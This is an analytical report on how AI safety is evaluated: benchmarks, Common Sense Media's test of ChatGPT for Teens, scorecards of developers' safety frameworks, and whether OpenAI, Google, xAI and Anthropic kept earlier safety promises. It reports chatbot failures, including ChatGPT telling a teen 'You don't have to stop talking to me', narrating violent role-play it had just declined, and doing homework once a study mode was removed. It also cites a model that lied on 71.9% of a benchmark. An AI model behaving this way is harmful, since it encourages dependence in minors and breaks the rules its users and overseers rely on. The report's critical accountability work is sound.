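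All the models in the main analysis were open and dated from 2024 or earlier. The researchers scored one leading closed model, GPT-4o, but only on capability, where it was clearly ahead of the rest. They suspect that two older robustness tests once measured something distinct from capability but stopped doing so as models improved, and they advise rechecking benchmarks as training methods change. A developer that cites a safety benchmark in 2026 should therefore be judged on how the benchmark correlates with capability among current models. The 2024 figures are only a reason to ask for newer ones.

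A low correlation does not guarantee quality either, as the paper acknowledges. A test of whether a model prefers blue to green might be unrelated to both capability and safety. On WMDP, a weak model can get an excellent score because it knows very little.

The paper criticizes "scalable oversight" most harshly. This is research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The paper treats GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions popular in this field, as a capability benchmark because models' scores on it have a 77.7% correlation with their general capabilities. But GPQA was designed to be hard enough for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from a system that outperforms them. Those experiments test how well the supervision works, which a model's raw score on the questions doesn't measure. The criticism is fair when someone offers the raw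 score as evidence of safety.

Hendrycks, who supplied the idea for the paper, had helped create several of the benchmarks it examines. Some of these did badly, including ETHICS and ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs on which vision models' results correlated 97.9% with their general accuracy. This makes it less likely that he chose the method to favour his own benchmarks.

### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

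On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that ChatGPT applies to users known or believed to be aged 13 to 17. In October Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, published a test of them. Robbie Torney, the non-profit's senior director of AI programs, said parents would take from the announcement that the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble, won't act like the child's friend, and won't just do the homework (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

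*ChatGPT for Teens*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute (part of Common Sense Media), compares test results from before and after the launch. Testers ran a full set of prompts on teenage accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again after the launch. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all, about half in each round, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

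OpenAI's published rules say that ChatGPT should not imply to teenagers that it has feelings. But when testers sent it 168 prompts about friendship and growing up, most replies were much the same as before the launch. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The rules also forbid violent role-play in the first person. ChatGPT declined to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, then began narrating it in the next sentence. It did refuse all the romantic and sexual role-play in the tests.

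The homework features are an example of a weak promise more than a broken one. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave the mode by deleting the word "@study" from a message. In the tests, ChatGPT then completed every assignment. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI says this is intentional and that it chose a flexible design after consulting education experts and teenagers. The institute accepts that OpenAI's help page describes the feature accurately. Outside the tutoring mode, a reminder about it appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% of them before the launch.

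Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or general medical help. ChatGPT offered one in 77% of these cases before the launch and 74% after, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. The share of replies that included a hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall and from 63% to 3% on depression, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also told more of the teenagers to involve a trusted adult (94%, up from 87%).

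ChatGPT scored below the institute's 95% pass mark on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. This shows a safety problem, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise, because the institute set the mark itself. The institute also warns that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not explain every difference.

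OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger dataset shows an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18. Both findings could be correct. In the tests, ChatGPT offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't call for them, so a growing total could include many referrals given to users who didn't need them.

### The dispute over parental alerts

The most serious disagreement is about the alerts parents are supposed to receive. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts and posed as four fictional teenagers in crisis, for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour, but no alerts arrived. Four alerts did arrive during the longer rounds of standard prompts, two before the launch and two after. The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on weeks of sensitive conversations than on how alarming a single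 conversation is.

OpenAI says, in a statement printed in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were active. It told the institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can be sent, and later added this to its help pages. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer. How well that answers the objection depends on how many accounts this was true of, and on whether the conversations took place after the three hours had passed.

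The institute's theory about account history is weaker than its finding that alerts are unreliable. One of the two alerts after the launch came on 28 August, only three days into that round of testing. The other, about disordered eating, came on 11 September, the day after OpenAI introduced alerts on that subject. Testers could check whether account history or a delay after linking is the better explanation by linking a new account, waiting a day and then starting the conversation. But a delay cannot easily explain why an account used for 251 prompts that warranted a crisis resource produced just two alerts.

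Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that, before testing, the institute had checked with OpenAI that the teen features were fully launched. Yet alerts about eating disorders began 23 days after OpenAI announced that it was adding them. If OpenAI did give that assurance, it was wrong about these alerts. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports OpenAI's statement that a technical fault may also have delayed messages. That might explain some of the missing alerts, but a parent would still have missed the warning.

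The test of age prediction was too short to show whether the system eventually works. Testers registered as 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and said outright that they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test does show that a 13-year-old can spend a week without the full protections.

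Engadget reports that the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the institute. Economists' work on certifiers suggests that such funding could lead to leniency, so a harsh verdict is somewhat more credible than a favourable one would have been. But Common Sense Media also campaigns for stronger protections for children, which gives it a reason to look for failures. Publishing the full conversations, with the time when testers linked each account, would let others check the verdict.

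Torney told Engadget that he saw the launch as "a marketing exercise" without matching changes in the chatbot. The unchanged friendly replies support his view, but the chatbot also refused sexual role-play and gave better replies on substance use, which is evidence against dismissing the whole product. Even where his charge holds, the test cannot show whether OpenAI knew that the chatbot fell short of its marketing, because that would require OpenAI's own test results from before the launch.

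## Outside scoring of commitments and conduct

A test like the one on ChatGPT for Teens takes months and covers a single product. Researchers who want to compare many developers usually read what each company has published and score it against a list of criteria instead. The resulting ranking is easy to report and advertise, but its meaning depends on what the researchers scored.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the wording of twelve safety frameworks. It was written for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies acted on their 2023 promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the broader *AI Safety Index*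 (2026). For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on matters ranging from model testing to lobbying.

### Which companies published a framework

Companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and whether they have done so is unusually easy to check. Stelling and colleagues count twelve signatories that have: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They name six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These figures come from a version of the paper revised around March 2026. They cover eighteen signatories rather than the original sixteen because other companies joined after the summit.

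Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either, but they never signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise made there. Counting broken promises would therefore make Alibaba and DeepSeek look better than Mistral, although none of the four companies had told the public at what level of danger it would stop.

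### What the frameworks commit developers to

A company can keep the Seoul promise with a document that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues therefore scored the content of each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion might be whether the company says how much risk it will accept. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores for consistency. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total.

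| Framework | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Setting limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
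| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best passage on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The marks are low, but the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. The last row is a fairer comparison, showing that a company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow arrangements such as internal audit and board risk committees from banking or aviation. Seven of the twelve frameworks don't mention internal audit.

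Even the 54% may partly reflect empty promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers class as leading developers. They suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

Much of the lost credit comes from discretionary wording, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Most frameworks use such wording even for decisions as serious as pausing development. xAI, for example, says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". If xAI kept a dangerous system running, nobody could show that it had broken this promise, because the company decides which risks are unjustifiable and says only that it may act on them.

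A second weakness is that companies don't define how much risk they will tolerate. A complete definition includes both a harm and a probability, such as SaferAI's example of less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to "heightened risk of severe harm" without explaining how severe the harm or how heightened the risk must be. OpenAI describes the harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no probability, so its text is compatible with either a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of such a disaster. No company scored above 25% on this group of criteria.

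Several frameworks also measure risk against competitors. The researchers scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company considers what it would do if a rival released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasons that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" and that it might therefore lower its own requirements. It would then also acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. This reasoning is sound for one company at one moment, but it can go wrong when every company uses it. Suppose two companies take turns, each allowing itself 10% more risk than the other currently poses. After ten turns, the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start.

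The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a real drawback, but if a company relaxes its own safeguards in response, it can set conditions that limit the danger of developers repeatedly weakening theirs to keep up with one another. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI allows itself such an adjustment only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

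Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both scores fell. Google DeepMind had promised that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". In the next version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and added a clause that lets it weigh its risks against competitors'. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases to "we may notify".

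These examples illustrate Zhu's finding that most changes to frameworks weaken or remove a commitment. Neither company clearly justified its change, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or just wanted less demanding commitments. A company may also change its public text without changing what it does. By contrast, Anthropic published a long explanation in February 2026 when it gave up its commitment to pause on its own. Its score of 34% applies to the earlier policy.

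Scores like these cannot show whether a company does what it has written. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores can also miss work that a company does but has not written into its framework. Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended red-teaming, the search for dangers that nobody has yet listed, but received no credit because its framework doesn't mention the practice. A company can also earn full marks for having a threshold that is too high to be useful. The researchers acknowledge all of this. Their scores are evidence of what companies have committed to do, and the text is the right place to look for that.

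### Public evidence on the 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues looked at conduct, as far as it was visible in public. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. Two of these cover whether the company uses outside red-teamers and whether it reports its models' limitations. For all 16 companies, the researchers searched for documents in which the company showed that it had done what each indicator described. They used only material that the companies had chosen to publish, and they stopped at the end of 2024, so the results don't show what the companies do now.

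The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company scored 100%, so those commitments could be documented. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies had promised to protect unreleased weights with cybersecurity, programmes to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over half.

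Those 11 zeros mean that the search did not find sufficient public evidence, and for most of them outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company with good security has a reason not to describe it to potential thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The promises were also narrow. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that never released such a model might have owed nothing.

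High scores also need careful reading, because the evidence for each "yes" is the company's own account. OpenAI's 83% shows that it documented most of what it had promised, without any outside check that the documents were accurate. Large companies publish more, which may partly explain why the Forum's members did so well. In an earlier round of ratings, SaferAI counted research papers and model cards as well as frameworks. It stopped counting the papers and model cards partly because this could favour bigger companies. The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything, since a company that ran a bug bounty in 2024 might have done so anyway.

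### An expert panel's grades

The Future of Life Institute tries to cover both promises and conduct. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from news reports, safety benchmarks, the companies' publications and their answers to a survey. They gave the evidence to the panel, which includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each member graded areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. The table shows the results overall and for two of the six areas.

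| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

OpenAI's grade appears as a C+ in one place in the report's text, but the C in the table matches its score because the institute rounds down. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B- and was also rounded down.

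"Existential safety" means preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities and might escape human control. No company got more than a D+ in this category, and six of the nine failed. Panel members found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and earned their marks mainly for their own research and their support for outside researchers. One member objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention".

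A company could fairly answer that these grades reflect the state of the science as well as its own conduct, because nobody knows how to control such systems. But continuing towards them anyway is still a choice, and the panel criticised it directly. Several members described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself.

The panel's most serious charge about promises was its finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the index quotes reviewers who call this "moving goalposts" and say that it has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the full report, the second remark comes from one reviewer and refers only to Anthropic, so the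 summary makes the judgement sound broader than it was.

Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause within days of each other in June 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said that he would support one. The Future of Life Institute points out that each endorsement depends on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies committed to slowing down or pausing first. A reasonable argument for this is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a conditional endorsement requires almost nothing of a company until the condition is met, so it is much weaker evidence of caution than the pledges it has replaced.

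One reviewer on the index's panel thought that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test for. The index adds that this invites a charge of "safety-washing", because companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. The evidence on testing gives this criticism some support. No company had run controlled trials to measure how much the models under review help people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some developers paid their external evaluators.

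The grades remain judgements, and the institute that publishes them has its own position on AI development. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could decline both and still be careful with its models, though both may be reasonable things to want. The institute leaves the grading to outsiders chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether the graders agreed on a C or gave very different grades that averaged to one.

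Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. Four companies have lower grades than in the Winter 2025 edition, including xAI, which fell from D to F. But the institute has since added indicators on military use and on major safety incidents, and a new expert has joined the panel. A company's grade could therefore fall even if its conduct had not worsened.

Five of the nine companies answered the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. OpenAI told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. It was also the only company to disclose how its external testing relates to internal use of a model, and it admitted that outside testers finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company for a period. Panel members criticised OpenAI for that, although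 companies that said nothing may do the same or worse. Scorers who mark a company down more for an admission than for silence give companies a reason to stop answering.

### Why the rankings differ

Five companies appear in both SaferAI's ranking and the Future of Life Institute's. Anthropic is first in both, OpenAI second and xAI last, and only Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. The rank correlation, calculated as it was earlier for safety benchmarks, is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. This is close agreement, though five companies is a very small sample.

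The swap depends on small choices about weighting. In SaferAI's ranking, Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind by less than one percentage point. If the criteria on reducing risks counted for 40% of the total and the other three groups for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21.0%. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is just as sensitive to the weighting. It comes mainly from the governance criteria, and OpenAI would be ahead if that group were left out.

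Stelling and colleagues say the rankings differ because they count different things. Meta explained how its models might contribute to a catastrophe and made more detailed promises about monitoring them after release, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary language. Scorers who also credit safety research and model cards tend to prefer Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also all published new versions of their frameworks by the time the institute's panel met.

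The agreement between the two rankings is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. The Future of Life Institute's own panel graded the safety frameworks, but it used SaferAI's indicators and some evidence that SaferAI supplied. Both rankings therefore probably miss anything important that SaferAI's criteria leave out. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's ranking. The researchers disclose this, and it doesn't necessarily mean they were lenient, since a company helped by people who think in terms of these criteria would naturally write a document that satisfies them. For the same reason, G42's score of 24% is weak evidence that it is more careful than Meta or Google DeepMind.

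### Early tools or public promises

Some defenders think scorers hold the frameworks to the wrong standard. They see a framework as an early tool for working out how to manage risks that nobody fully understands. In their view, vague language leaves a company room to learn, and rigid commitments can distort its assessment of risk by fixing the answer in advance. Some of the companies' explanations fit this account. Cohere left the danger of AI systems that act or copy themselves autonomously out of its framework because it considers the research on such threats too immature. xAI argues in its framework that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark.

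Stelling and colleagues distinguish between a framework that guides a company's internal learning and one that lets outsiders hold the company to account. They conclude that the current documents are better suited to internal learning, but they don't say which purpose is the right one.

The defence works better for a company that presents its framework as a draft than for one that seeks credit for binding itself. Anthropic called its policy "a first-of-its-kind public commitment", under which it would neither build nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. A reader who trusted the company because of that statement was relying on it as a promise. The distinction between a draft and a commitment matters more now that California can fine developers for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a new reason to keep the wording loose.

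### Three tests for the September 2026 accord

Wang and colleagues end with advice to governments that collect such promises. A commitment should be precise, stating a goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. It should be aimed at companies for which it makes sense. The public should be able to verify it, for instance through a report that each company publishes six months after signing. The 2023 text was often imprecise. For example, companies promised "empowering trust and safety teams", but there is no agreed way to tell whether a team has been empowered. The promise to set up bounties or prizes for people who find flaws is much easier to check, because outsiders can see a bounty programme and try to use it.

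On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

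These terms are more precise than those of 2023, since a company either has an auditor or it doesn't. But companies already use the word "audit" for very different things. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its own procedures, but explicitly excludes whether the results were safe. OpenAI's framework requires independent audits of its security controls. The Future of Life Institute found no audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Unless the accord specifies what the auditor must examine, Anthropic could satisfy it without changing its current practice, and the other companies could choose the easiest kind of audit. Board committees vary too. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision to release a model, while Meta's framework doesn't specify what power its board has over such decisions.

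The accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments, which set the same terms for sixteen very different companies. Five of its six signatories train leading models. The sixth, Nvidia, develops some models but mainly sells chips, so "internal controls" ought to mean something different for it, such as checks on who buys its products. An auditor or a board committee makes sense at any of the six.

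The third test is the hardest to pass. A company can prove that it has an auditor by naming the firm, but if the findings go only to the board, outsiders will learn nothing about safety and will be unable to tell a clean report from a suppressed one. SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including all six signatories, and gave all twelve zero on letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Because the accord is voluntary, a government overseer could ask to see the findings but could not insist. If the companies followed the advice to publish a report after six months, the first reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

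## Four safety promises and what became of them

It is too early to judge the September 2026 accord, but developers have had years to keep or break some older promises. Critics have accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of going back on the four described here. The exact wording of each promise determines whether the company broke it or had promised very little.

### OpenAI's 20% for superalignment

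In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised compute for the work, the computing power that AI companies rarely have enough of. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) worded the promise in two ways. In the first paragraph, the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

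Journalists interpreted OpenAI's pledge differently. The Decoder took it to mean 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had already secured. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could mean a fifth of everything the company would acquire by 2027. The difference is large for a fast-growing company. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and went on to use 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the next four years, or 1,500 in all. It would have had to give superalignment 20 units, about 1.3% of the total, on the first reading and 300 units on the second.

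The words "to date" favour the smaller amount. But *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one source who said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate it. The promise might have meant an equal share each year, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got far less through the company's quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published some research, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling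 for compute".

Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If that person is right, the falling-out between Sutskever and Altman can't be the whole explanation.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and argued for rigorous testing of the models under development, with less emphasis on theories about how to make future models safe. Their position may explain why the team lost favour, but they did not say how much compute OpenAI spent on the problem.

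OpenAI could still point out that it had promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and had written that it expected "many teams to contribute". That defence may hold, but OpenAI would need to show how much compute the other teams used. It could also point out that it had until July 2027 to deliver, but it is hard to believe that it still intended to when it had just disbanded the team it called its "chief basic research bet".

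OpenAI therefore probably broke the promise as its own team understood it. But the wording was weak enough for the company to dispute this, and outsiders can't settle the matter without its records. In CSET's terms, the pledge was an installment cost, because OpenAI got credit for it immediately but had to fulfill it later.

### Google's reports on its safety tests

In July 2023, Google and six other companies made promises to the White House, including one to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include the safety evaluations that the companies had carried out and could responsibly make public, but the text set no deadline for publication.

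Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. Critics complained that the card was late and contained too little about dangerous capabilities. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers had checked the model.

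Calling a model "experimental" doesn't answer the main complaint. If a model can help someone do harm, it can do so from the first day the public can use it, so outsiders need the test results by then. But Google did publish a report, and it had never said how soon it would, so it is hard to say that Google broke its promise. If it had promised to publish on the day of release, publishing later would clearly have broken that promise.

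A similar dispute arose in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a public dashboard called Watchtower that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of the group's findings. On 12 February, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with symbols, on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

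The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the new Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that the public therefore had access to a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the old one.

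The inference is reasonable, but the jump in score doesn't prove it, because letting a model work on a problem for longer can also raise its score. The passage Gallagher quotes commits Google to carrying out evaluations, which Google says it did. Without seeing those evaluations, outsiders cannot tell whether Google kept this promise.

A promise is easier to check when it includes a number, though a company can still dispute what the promise covers. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. By Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI said the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control may be greater with coding models, since they often act on their own. This is a good objection, because the rule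 was meant to limit that danger. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit.

Gallagher classes the Google case as evading the rules and the xAI case as ignoring them. Anthropic, in this classification, changed the rules.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if a model reached a capability threshold before the safeguards were ready, regardless of what its competitors were doing.

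Under Anthropic's original pledge, whether it paused depended only on whether its safeguards were ready. The company had already loosened this by May 2025, when its policy let it take less careful rivals into account. Version 3.0, of February 2026, went much further. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause now also depends on Anthropic being well ahead, which is rarely clear at the leading edge of AI development.

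Anthropic staff gave several reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic itself ran the tests for whether a model had reached a threshold, and a positive result could have forced the company into a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe this pressure had led it to make any unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

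When Anthropic announced the new version, it also said that the science of testing was less clear than it had hoped. For many models, nobody could show that they were dangerous or rule it out. It added that governments had been slow to regulate and that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It argued that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish roadmaps of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

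Karnofsky's reason counts against both the old policy and the tests done under it. If staff were under great pressure to find that a model was safe, outsiders should trust that finding less. Removing the pledge reduces that pressure. Anthropic could instead have kept the pledge and let an external evaluator decide whether a model had reached the threshold, although an evaluator that depends on the company for access might feel some of the same pressure.

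Competition is harder to accept as a reason for changing course. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is only needed when pausing would hurt the company. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies of this kind "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and compute suppliers would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Kaplan's explanation is close to what they expected, although he may still be right about the danger of stopping alone.

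If Gallagher is right, California's law on safety frameworks would not have held Anthropic to its pledge either. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards. The detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was voluntary, so the company could remove them.

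The pledge was weak because Anthropic could repeal it at the moment it began to matter. There is no good evidence that the company broke it while it was in force, and Anthropic published both the changes and its reasons, which is better than quietly ignoring a rule. But somebody who took a job at Anthropic in 2024 because of the pledge has a fair complaint. Because of this change, the Future of Life Institute's panel counted Anthropic among four companies that had weakened their pause commitments.

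### OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models

OpenAI still has a rule about when to stop developing a model. It published the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023 as "a living document" that it expected to revise. The current rule comes from the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

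A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (ones the software's makers don't yet know about) "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The rule is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI can lift the halt by specifying standards that it chooses itself. A separate passage requires OpenAI to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while it develops a Critical model, but OpenAI also judges what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted after the 2025 revision, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that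 level.

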